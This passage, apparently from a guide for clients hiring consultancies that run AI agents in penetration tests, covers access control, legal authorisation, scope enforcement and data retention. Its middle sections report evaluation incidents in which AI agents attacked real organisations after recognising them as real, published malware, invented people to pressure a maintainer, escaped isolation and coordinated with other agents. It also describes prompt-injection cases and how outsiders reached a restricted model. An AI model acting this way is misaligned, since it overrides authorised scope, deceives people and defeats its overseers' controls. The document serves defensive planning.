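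Article 27 covers the testers rather than their tools, so a consultancy can meet every requirement without mentioning that an agent will issue most of the commands. Using an agent makes two of the requirements, the audit report and the insurance, harder to satisfy. An audit report from before the firm adopted the model describes a different way of working, and the firm's professional risk insurer may not have considered damage from actions an agent took without instruction. The client should ask for a current report and for written confirmation that the policy covers the use of agents. DORA sets separate duties for the contract itself.

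The insurer in the illustration has commissioned an ordinary penetration test, so Article 27 does not bind its consultancy. The insurer still uses the article's five requirements as a checklist.

### Settings that limit stolen access

Even an honest, well-qualified consultant can lose a laptop. A thief can gain a consultancy's access by stealing a password, an API key or a session token (the data that keeps a browser logged in), and no single setting protects all three.

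With single sign-on, when the consultancy disables somebody in its directory, that person can no longer log in to any connected service. Without it, an administrator has to remember each account, and a former employee may keep a working password for any account the administrator forgets. Single sign-on works only if the consultancy enforces it. Anthropic's *Set up single sign-on (SSO)* warns that verifying the company's web domain does not by itself change how anyone logs in. Single sign-on also concentrates the risk, since one stolen directory login may give access to every connected service.

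Hardware security keys protect that login. Each key is a small device that stores a secret and uses it to answer a challenge from the genuine website. A fake page at another address cannot get an answer that works on the real site, so a consultant who falls for a phishing email does not give away the account. OpenAI requires individual users to keep the secret on the physical device and does not accept passkeys that sync between phones and computers. A hardware key does not help after the consultant has logged in, because malware on the laptop can copy the session token. The firm therefore also needs to control the devices.

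API keys need different treatment because a program cannot touch a hardware key. Anthropic currently allows API keys under Defense Access only if they expire within seven days, and will disallow them from 15 December. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived pass. The pass soon expires if it leaks, whereas an API key accidentally published with code can work for months.

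Restricting API access to a list of allowed network addresses limits where a thief can use a stolen key. OpenAI requires such a list by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, and requests from any other address fail. In the illustration, the test machine sits inside the insurer's network. If it shares an internet connection with the insurer's offices, every computer there has the permitted address. The consultancy should send the agent's traffic through an address that nothing else uses, although this won't stop a thief who controls the test machine.

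Separate projects limit which keys can reach a cyber model. A project is a compartment in a firm's OpenAI account with its own keys and settings. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in the default project, where a key issued for a consultancy's office chatbot could otherwise reach a model with reduced refusals. Anthropic uses workspaces for the same purpose. A consultancy should go further and create a separate project or workspace for each client, so that it can close one without interrupting tests for the others.

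Settings that are off by default also limit who gets access. After OpenAI approves a firm, its employees can't use Daybreak until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, each user must also turn on a setting before sending a request. Anthropic likewise requires an administrator to assign access on its Enterprise plan, but every user on a Team plan gets it automatically. Team plans are limited to Defense Access, so users never get the offensive tiers automatically.

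OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber prevents a user from reaching a stronger model merely by knowing its name. In April, outsiders got into Anthropic's most closely guarded model partly by guessing its name. Even at a firm with Daybreak Red, a request for GPT-6 Cyber fails, whether or not it selects Red, until OpenAI has approved the firm for that model and verified its security setup.

### The Mythos Preview incident

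A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which broke the story on 21 April. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source familiar with the matter who feared reprisal, and it also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

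One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's report. The reports do not identify Mercor as the contractor. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) adds that the group used internet search tools common among security researchers.

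The details helped the group guess where the model was. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), members knew how Anthropic formatted the web addresses of its other models and tried the obvious one for Mythos. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security described the method as just changing a model name. The two descriptions are compatible. The contractor's access got the group into a place where Anthropic's models were available, and the guess led them to one they were not supposed to have.

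Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. The members were reportedly curious about unreleased models and avoided offensive tasks to escape notice. The source also claimed the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models. On 23 April, 16 days after the launch, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access.

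Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or anything beyond that vendor. Its statement did not confirm the guessed address, the Mercor connection or the other models. None of these accounts gives the result of the investigation or mentions any alarm before Bloomberg's report.

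David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That is a good argument for limiting how many people can use the model. He also concluded that China must already have breached it, but the success of one forum with an insider does not show that.

The reports don't say whether the contractor's own account was entitled to use Mythos Preview, and which control would have worked depends on that. If it was not, the guess would have been useless had the server checked on every request that the account was approved for that model. If it was, the group had a valid login and the problem was sharing. A hardware key makes sharing harder, because the account holder has to be present or hand over the key, but they can still log in and let others use the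 session. A list of allowed network addresses would have stopped forum members from connecting from home, unless they went through the vendor's own machines.

A seven-day limit on API keys would also have helped if the group was using a key. At least 14 days passed between the first access and Bloomberg's report, so the key would have expired at least once. The contractor could have fetched another, but each renewal would have given the vendor a chance to notice the group's access.

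Much like that vendor, a consultancy holds valid credentials on premises the developer does not control, and its staff know other people who would be eager to try the model.

### When a government withdraws access

Good vetting does not protect a client from a government order that cuts off access to a model. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Axios, so the ban came within about three weeks of its launch. The directive cut off both models for everybody, including Americans. A nationality rule is awkward to apply to a service whose accounts usually identify a person by employer and email address.

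Access returned in stages, starting with the approved US organisations. By 21 August Anthropic was offering scans with Mythos 5 to all its Enterprise customers, without mentioning a nationality condition. Its current rules for Defense and Red Team Access do not list citizenship as a requirement. The government still has a say in Specialized Access, and Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

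For a multinational team, nationality matters as well as location. US export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so moving the work to New York might not help a consultant with an Indian passport. Suppose five of the 12 consultants in the illustration are foreign nationals. If the developer could apply such an order person by person, the other seven could continue. Under a general pause like the one in June, none could, even if all 12 were American.

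Choosing consultants by citizenship in anticipation of another order is therefore a mistake, and it may also breach discrimination law. The consultancy should instead arrange a backup model in advance. The backup needs approval from both its developer and the client, which can take weeks, so day 15 of a test is too late to apply. If its developer is also American, the same order may cover the backup, and the team would then have to use an open-weight model or work by hand.

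An agent that loses access to its model mid-task may also leave things behind, such as a test account with a weak password or a program it installed on a server. The consultancy needs to keep a running list of these on its own systems, so that people can read it and clean up without the model.

### Twelve accounts and one departure

Before the first day, the insurer in the illustration receives the names of the 12 consultants and checks their identities. The consultancy creates a separate project for the test and gives each consultant an individual account, protected by a hardware key. It adds all 12 to a group in its staff directory and sets their membership to expire at the end of day 42, so nobody has to remember to remove them. The insurer gives each consultant their own login to its network, which expires the same day.

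The consultancy must also track how many seats it uses across all its clients. If it uses Anthropic's Red Team Access, this team takes 12 of its 75 seats, and each administrator of its Console account takes another. Six teams of this size would leave three seats for administrators. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, exceeding the cap cuts off access until the firm is back within it, so adding one person too many for another client could halt the insurer's test.

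On day 20, one of the consultants resigns to join a competitor. Disabling the consultant's directory account leaves several risks unaddressed.

| What the consultant may still have | What it allows | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| An open session on a laptop or phone | Use of the model until the session ends | The consultancy ends all sessions and takes back the devices |
| A copy of the project's API key | Use of the model without any login | The consultancy cancels the key and issues a new one |
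| A login to the insurer's network | A position inside the network | The insurer disables it |
| An agent still working on a task | Further commands in the consultant's name | The consultancy stops the agent or assigns it to a colleague |
| Passwords and exploits from the first 20 days | A way back in | The insurer changes the passwords and repairs the worst flaws first |

Neither company can do all of this alone, so the consultancy has to call the insurer the same day, preferably before the consultant has left the building. OpenAI has separate controls for access through ChatGPT or Codex accounts and access through API projects, so removing a person from one does not remove them from the other. Changes can take 10 to 15 minutes to apply. After that, the consultancy should try the old login and the old key to make sure both fail.

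The last row of the table is the hardest to handle because nobody can revoke what a person remembers. If the agent found a password to the backup system on day 12, the departing consultant may know it. The insurer would normally wait for the final report before starting repairs, but it should change that password immediately.

If the consultancy gives the vacant account to a replacement, the records will attribute the replacement's work to somebody who has left, and will be useless in any later dispute. A replacement needs an individual account, the insurer's consent and, under Anthropic's rules, a place on the team named in the firm's application. It may be simpler to continue with 11 people. The team would lose 22 of its 504 planned consultant-days, or about 4 per cent.

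A client can look for signs of poor access control without special tools. If 12 people are at work but only nine accounts have been active, some of them are sharing accounts. An account that is active through the night may be in use by a long-running agent or by two people in different time zones, and the consultancy should be able to say which. The departed consultant's name should not appear in any record after day 20. On day 43, the insurer asks for a list of everyone who still has access to the project and the time each account was last used. The list of people should be empty, and the consultancy should explain any use after the end date, even if someone was only finishing the report.

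## Authorising the work and keeping the model within scope

A developer's approval allows a consultancy to use a cyber-capable model, but only someone with authority over a computer can give permission to break into it. The insurer in the illustration shares control of 1,400 machines with other companies, so no single company can authorise the whole test.

### Who can give permission

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). Anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" and obtains information from it commits an offence. This applies to any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every networked machine. A person who is allowed to use a computer but uses that access to obtain or alter information that is off limits to them "exceeds authorized access"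 and faces the same penalties. The Act also punishes damage, which includes any impairment to a system's availability, so an intruder who crashes a server can be guilty of causing damage without having meant to.

Congress made an exception for law enforcement agencies but none for security testers, and it did not define authorisation. A tester's protection therefore depends on having permission from someone entitled to give it. If that permission is invalid, the tester's fee could expose them to a longer sentence. The maximum for a first offence of obtaining information is normally one year, but it rises to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

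British law is more explicit about who can consent. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do anything with the intention of gaining access they know to be unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 17 defines access as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. That wording matters to a consultancy because a client who agrees to a database scan has not necessarily agreed to let the testers copy the database.

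Neither law mentions software that chooses its own next step. Section 17 treats a person who causes an unauthorised act like the person who does it, so a consultant who points an agent at a forbidden machine is in the same position as one who types the commands. The case is harder when an agent goes out of scope while nobody is watching. The section 1 offence requires knowledge, so the consultant may have a defence at first, but that defence becomes much weaker if the consultant sees where the agent is and lets it continue.

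### The arrests in Iowa

Iowa's State Court Administration hired Coalfire Labs, a Colorado security firm, to test the physical and network security of its courts. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, two of the firm's testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm. They showed their authorisation papers to the deputies who responded, which seemed to settle the matter, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, insisted that only he could authorise such work, and had both men charged with burglary. They went to jail on $100,000 bail, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020).

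County officials argued that the testers' letter was invalid because the county, not the state, owned the courthouse, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. Two former federal prosecutors who investigated for the court system could not settle the point. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the state appeared to have authority over security in the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but the investigators found it unclear whether that authority covered the rest of the building.

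The contract was ambiguous about entry after business hours, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. Court officials said they had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to records, not "forced entry into a building", although the Associated Press noted that the contract seemed to outline plans for break-ins at three sites. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the client had authorised physical testing at five locations.

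Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020, and the two men sued. The case ended on 21 January 2026 with a $600,000 payment, which their lawyer, Diaz (2026), announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. The testers regard the payment as confirmation that they had permission, but a settlement is not a ruling, so it leaves open whether the state could authorise a break-in at a building it did not own.

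An insurer whose records are on a supplier's server is in much the same position as the Iowa courts, because it uses property that belongs to someone else, and the owner may well call the police. After the arrests, Iowa's chief justice ordered that a lawyer review every testing contract and that the court administrator personally approve each one, with advice from sheriffs and others. A company can adopt the same rules before its first test. It should also make sure that someone with authority at each affected organisation knows about the test and will answer the phone at night, even if the ordinary security staff have not been told.

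### What the insurer can and cannot authorise

The insurer in the illustration can authorise tests on the 2,600 machines it runs itself. For the 900 machines in the public cloud, it can give permission only within the provider's rules. It controls the software on those machines, but the provider owns the hardware and the systems that manage it, and other customers may be using the same equipment. The consultancy should read the current rules before the test. If it is unclear whether an agent may do the testing, the consultancy should get a written answer from the provider.

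The remaining 500 machines belong to seven suppliers, and each supplier has to consent separately. If a supplier rents servers from a cloud company, that company's rules apply too. By the first day, four suppliers, who own 310 of the machines, have signed. The other three, who own 190, have not replied.

| Machines | Who has agreed | What the agent may do | What remains forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
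| 2,560 ordinary machines run by the insurer | The insurer's chief information officer | Scan them, and exploit flaws with a consultant's approval | Deleting or altering business records; deliberately overloading a system |
| 40 machines that pay out claims | The same officer and the head of claims | Scan them slowly; exploit flaws only on Saturday nights, with an insurer's engineer present | Everything else |
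| 900 rented cloud machines | The insurer, within the provider's rules | Whatever the rules permit | The provider's own systems and other customers' machines |
| 310 machines run by four suppliers | The insurer and each supplier, in writing | The methods each supplier has accepted | The suppliers' other systems |
| 190 machines run by three suppliers | Nobody with the authority to do so | Nothing | All contact |

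The scope therefore covers 3,810 machines, or about 95 per cent of the total. Any machine not on the list is out of scope, even if it turns up during the test and appears to belong to the insurer. The list identifies machines by address as well as by name, since two companies can have similar names. Each supplier's letter also gives the dates, says that an AI agent will do some of the work, and names the company that hosts the model.

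The scope also needs to name who can change it. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, advised service providers to record in their contracts and working instructions which systems they may test and who can authorise advanced actions. If a fifth supplier consents by phone on day 18, for example, the consultant who takes the call should not be able to add the supplier's machines to the list on their own authority.

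### Why a prompt does not enforce the scope

The consultancy should put the scope into the agent's instructions, but it cannot rely on the model to follow them. A model's output is probabilistic, so instructions can make some outputs much less likely but not impossible. A firewall that drops all traffic to the 190 excluded machines works the same way whatever the model generates. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws this distinction between measures that shape what an agent tends to do and measures that limit what it can do. It also reports that Anthropic's models have left a restricted environment to complete a task.

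Another weakness is that a model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so an agent may follow a sentence in a file it opens as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The old file-transfer server in the illustration is full of claims from the public. Any claimant could have added a line telling AI systems to send whatever they find to an outside address, perhaps years ago and with a different system in mind. An agent with reduced refusals and access to the insurer's network would be unusually valuable to redirect.

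Models have become good at resisting such text. Anthropic reports that, in one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. The lower figure is probably the better guide here, because text left in a file cannot adapt. However, an agent may read thousands of files in 42 days, and a single successful attack could be serious.

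Consultants can also bring in hostile instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included a request to send the colleague's login credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, there was little to mark it as suspicious, and Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network traffic would have stopped the credentials from being sent. Testers often share prompts, so a consultancy should treat prompts from outside the team as cautiously as outside software.

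### The boundary failures of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity evaluations had attacked real systems. The agents worked under different conditions, which affect how much a client should worry.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, groups them into three incidents. The models had to find a piece of secret information in an outside evaluation partner's simulated network. They had received safety training but ran without the usual filters and misuse monitoring. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, they did.

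The three models reacted differently when they reached real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, and in all four it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which then ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it went on to conclude, on poor evidence, that everything around it was simulated.
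- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it had concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic initially judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed more of the blame on the models, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

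AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to solve the task.

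The most serious failure happened at OpenAI, where agents escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Its agents exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope.

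In OpenAI's account, an agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover a real outside company. Another agent then posted the word "GO", and the first took this as permission and continued. A consultancy that runs several agents should therefore make sure that no agent can approve another's work.

### What carries over to client work

All of these were evaluations, and none of the three disclosures describes a consultancy working for a client. AISI added that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is only mildly reassuring, because victims do not always notice intrusions. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them.

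The figures do not give a rate for commercial tests either. Anthropic found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. The gap mainly shows how much the rate depends on the model, the task and the access. AISI's runs were also not independent, because most of its cases came from a single sustained line of activity in which later agents reused accounts and files left by an earlier one.

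Some of the conditions would be unusual in a client's network. A consultancy does not normally run the same puzzle hundreds of times with nobody watching, and it does not tell the agent that the network is imaginary. Its agents would also have ordinary working instructions and supervision, which make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated its evaluation with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

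The absence of safeguards carries over to consultancy work, at least in part. Clients hire an approved consultancy because its model refuses fewer requests, and Anthropic confirmed that the partners' version of Mythos 5 also runs without cyber safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic had issued some safe practices for outside evaluators but was still developing those for partners. A client should ask the consultancy whether it has received the partner practices and what it has changed as a result.

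Agents on client networks will also face tasks they cannot complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not succeed by permitted means looked for other means. An agent facing a well-defended server is in the same situation, so the better the client's security, the more often the agent will be stuck. The consultancy should tell the agent that "no way in found" is an acceptable result, and give each task a time limit after which the agent stops and reports.

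Staying within scope is in one respect harder on a client's network than in an evaluation. Anthropic's test model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In a penetration test every target is real and the agent has permission to attack most of them, so it can't use that fact to decide when to stop. A supplier's excluded server may look exactly like the permitted server next to it, and the agent can tell them apart only by checking the scope list.

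The wording of the instructions matters for the same reason. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a factual claim, and if it is false, it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of an exercise. The insurer's consultancy should therefore tell the agent not to contact the 190 excluded machines, even if the consultancy believes the firewall blocks access to them.

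### Limits outside the agent's control

The consultancy and the insurer can now build the scope into the network, beginning with the limits that depend least on anyone's attention.

The first control is to restrict the test machine's network access. It should have none by default, and the insurer then opens connections to the permitted addresses and to the model. The firewall must run on separate equipment, because an agent that gains full control of the test machine could change any rule stored there. Another barrier must separate the insurer's network from its suppliers. The purpose of the test is to move from machine to machine, and an agent that has taken over a permitted server can use any connection that server has, including one to an excluded supplier.

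Even the connection to the model needs a filter. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could make one of its products upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The network rules allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic's own address. The company now lets through only requests that carry the session's own credentials. The insurer can require the same restriction, so that the agent can reach the consultancy's project and no other account.

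Testers regularly download tools and look up known flaws, so cutting off the rest of the internet makes their work harder. The consultancy can load what it needs in advance and have a person fetch anything else. This takes some extra time, but AISI, which gave its agents open internet access so that they could do these things, has since decided that such access must be justified each time.

The consultancy should then test the barriers. Anthropic recommends checking the configuration before every evaluation and having the model look for a way out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. A clean result is encouraging but weak evidence that the barriers will hold, because OpenAI had also tested its isolated environment before its agents found previously unknown flaws.

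Narrow, temporary credentials limit what the agent can do on the machines it reaches. The insurer gives it an account for the part of the network it is testing that day, and the account expires that evening. Keys that the agent software needs, such as the one for the model, stay outside the environment where the agent runs commands, so the agent cannot copy them, either on its own or because of hostile text it reads. The agent will also find passwords that nobody gave it. These are legitimate findings, but the agent needs approval before using them, because a password from the insurer's server may also give access to a supplier's.

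Read-only access is the sensible default for any account the insurer provides. An agent that can read a database's settings but not change them cannot corrupt the claims in it. In a penetration test, however, a successful exploit often gives the agent access that nobody granted, including the ability to write and delete data. The insurer then depends on approvals, backups and the ability to stop the agent.

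### How much a person should approve

Requiring a person to approve every command can leave consultants no time for other work, even though it looks like the safest arrangement. Suppose each of the 12 consultants in the illustration runs one agent, which proposes two commands a minute for eight hours. At 30 seconds per command, a consultant would need the whole eight hours to read the agent's 960 commands, and the insurer would be paying 12 skilled testers only to approve them.

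Testers asked to approve each of the model's commands would probably not check them very carefully. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of permission requests, and paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Those users were also mostly programmers working on their own projects, and a tester in someone else's network has more reason to be careful. Even so, a tester who has to approve hundreds of commands in a day will read the later ones less closely, and one of those may target a supplier's system that is out of scope.

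Anthropic reduced Claude Code's requests for permission by 84 per cent when it confined the tool to a workspace without network access by default. A similar reduction would leave each consultant in the illustration with about 154 requests a day, or 77 minutes of reading. The reduction may well be smaller in a penetration test, because more of the agent's commands are risky by design.

Software can also do part of the approving. Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code checks commands before they run and catches about 83 per cent of cases in which Claude Code oversteps its task. That is useful as a second check, but it misses about one case in six, which is too many if a command could stop the payment of claims.

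The best compromise is to save people's attention for actions with serious consequences. In the illustration, the two companies agree on these rules:

| Proposed action | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Scanning or reading a machine within the scope | Nobody; the network limits apply |
| Running an exploit on an ordinary machine | The consultant in charge of the agent |
| Using a password that the agent has found | A second consultant, after checking which machines it opens |
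| Running an exploit on a machine that pays out claims | A consultant and the insurer's engineer |
| Contacting a machine outside the scope | Nobody can approve it during the test; the owner must first consent in writing |

The request should show the exact command and the target's address as well as the agent's explanation, because the explanation can be wrong. A model that has wrongly classified a target as permitted will describe it as permitted. If nobody answers, the agent waits. This may delay the work by a night, but the consultancy can reduce the delay by having the agent scan overnight and leaving the exploits for the morning.

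The consultancy can check whether approvers are still reading requests by adding a few each week that they ought to reject, such as a harmless command addressed to an excluded machine. An approver who accepts one needs a rest or fewer requests to review. The first days are a good time to find out how many requests a person can handle. OpenAI advises organisations new to Daybreak to start with a narrow task and to name the person who runs it and the person who reviews it. The insurer's consultancy begins with 50 ordinary machines in one office.

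### Speed limits and the stop procedure

A rate limit caps how many commands an agent can send and how many machines it can contact in a given time. This protects fragile systems. OpenAI's agents knocked out an internal software service with their constant activity on 4 July, days before they attacked Hugging Face. A rate limit also gives people a chance to notice a mistake. The test model that scanned 9,000 targets contacted more than twice as many as the insurer's entire scope contains, and a counter set to halt the agent at a few hundred an hour would probably have caught the error early.

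The limits should vary with the target. On the 40 machines that pay out claims, the insurer allows one command at a time, with a pause after each command to check that the machines still respond. The agent software should not enforce the limits alone, because the agent may start programs on other machines, and those programs may send their own traffic. The insurer's network equipment can apply a second cap.

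The two companies need a procedure for incidents that they have already tried before one happens. AISI says its team began its review within minutes of an alert about unusual data transfers, and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The response was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had only general security monitoring at the time, and is now introducing a system that monitors each evaluation and can block an action as it happens. Anthropic has a similar filter for its own evaluations, which blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

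Agents also keep working while staff decide whether an alarm is real. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the illustration, 12 agents at two commands a minute would issue another 720 commands in that half hour. A client whose live systems are at risk should stop the agents first and investigate afterwards. If the stop proves needless, the consultancy loses an hour or two of a 42-day test.

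The day before the test begins, the insurer and the consultancy hold a drill. An agent starts a harmless program on three machines, and the insurer's duty manager, who has not been told the time in advance, gives the order to stop. The consultancy shuts down the agent software, the insurer disconnects the test machine and disables the agent's accounts, and both look for anything still running. The first attempt takes 19 minutes because the program on the third machine keeps running and nobody has a login that can end it. The insurer creates an emergency account that can, and the second attempt takes four minutes. The insurer opens the firewall to the first 50 machines only after this second attempt.

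## Protecting client data and deciding who keeps the logs

The agent software sends client data out of the network all day in the results it returns to the model, and nobody selects that data beforehand. The insurer in the illustration can stop an agent within minutes, but it cannot take back medical history that has already reached the developer. It therefore has to decide before the test what data the model may receive and who may keep a copy.

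### What the agent sends out

| Data | How it gets into a prompt | What the consultancy may keep | What the host or developer could learn | Who can remove or mask it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The agent reads a program to look for flaws | Copies on the test machine, extracts in the report | How the program works, and any password a programmer left in it | The client holds back files the test doesn't need; the consultancy scans the rest for passwords |
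| Network maps | A scan returns names, addresses and software versions | The whole map | Where the valuable machines are | The agent software replaces names with codes |
| Passwords | The agent opens a settings file or an old script | A list, as evidence | A way in, until the client changes them | The agent software replaces each one with a label |
| Personal records | The agent opens a database or a document | Screenshots and samples | Names, addresses, illnesses | The client plants an invented record for the agent to find |
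| Privileged documents | The agent searches a file server and opens a legal folder | Whatever it copied | The client's legal advice | The client puts the folders out of scope |

Privileged documents are confidential communications with lawyers, which a court normally cannot force a company to disclose. In some countries a company can lose that protection by sharing the documents with outsiders, so the insurer should keep the agent out of legal folders altogether rather than rely on a filter.

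Which company receives all this depends on how the consultancy accesses the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor (the company that handles data on a customer's behalf) for its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor and the retained records stay in its environment. If a consultancy says only that it uses Claude "through Amazon", the insurer can't tell who holds the records, because that could mean either Claude Platform on AWS or Bedrock.

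Passwords are the easiest item to hide because the model can work without seeing them. The agent software can give the model a label such as CREDENTIAL-17 and substitute the real password when it runs the command. Each password must have the same label wherever it appears. If the file-transfer server and the backup system share a password but the software gives it two labels, the model cannot detect the reuse, which may be the most important finding of the test.

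Masking machine names removes more useful information. Replacing a server name like "backup-payments" with a code deprives the model of a useful hint. Since a real intruder would see the same names, the insurer could reasonably send them unmasked and rely on the terms to control retention.

The model seldom needs personal records. It can prove that an intruder could read the scanned claims by listing the folder and opening one dummy claim that the insurer put there. Even the list needs filtering, because a file name may contain a policyholder's name and illness. Anthropic warns customers that health information typically appears in file names as well as in the files.

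Software can do some of the masking. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that in April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which finds and hides names, addresses and account numbers in text. But the insurer's old claims are scanned images, so other software would first have to turn them into text, and a misread name could slip past the filter. The planted claim tests the filter. If the invented policyholder appears in the consultancy's record of outgoing prompts, the filter has failed, and the consultancy can fix it before the agent reaches any real claims.

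### Why developers want logs and clients don't

Until this year, many regulated companies relied on zero data retention (ZDR), a developer's commitment not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Developers now argue that they cannot protect their strongest models if they delete this data immediately.

An attacker can spread an attack over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Either conversation could come from an honest administrator. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt,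 hoping one will get past the safeguards. The attack is hard to miss when hundreds of these prompts are seen together, though any one of them may look like a clumsy question.

For a consultancy's clients, the best argument for keeping logs is that they can help detect the use of stolen accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted misuse with stolen enterprise credentials and says such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The forum members who gained access to Mythos Preview in April reportedly avoided offensive tasks, so a filter that checked each request separately would have found little to block. A log showing unfamiliar users at odd hours might have revealed them.

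Regulated companies generally accepted this reasoning, but many still found the models difficult to use. If the developer stores their data, these companies have to notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audit. Many also have strict rules about who may read legal advice or information that could move a share price, and the developer's reviewers aren't cleared to read it. Penetration test clients also worry that one break-in at the developer could expose the unfixed flaws of many companies.

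Anthropic wrote in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that it expected customers to dislike its retention policy and saw real risks to its business. Its willingness to risk losing customers makes the security motive more believable, but doesn't show that 30 days is the right retention period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not argued for that number.

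### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule covers Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the Fable versions of the same models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic keeps prompts to these models and their replies for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

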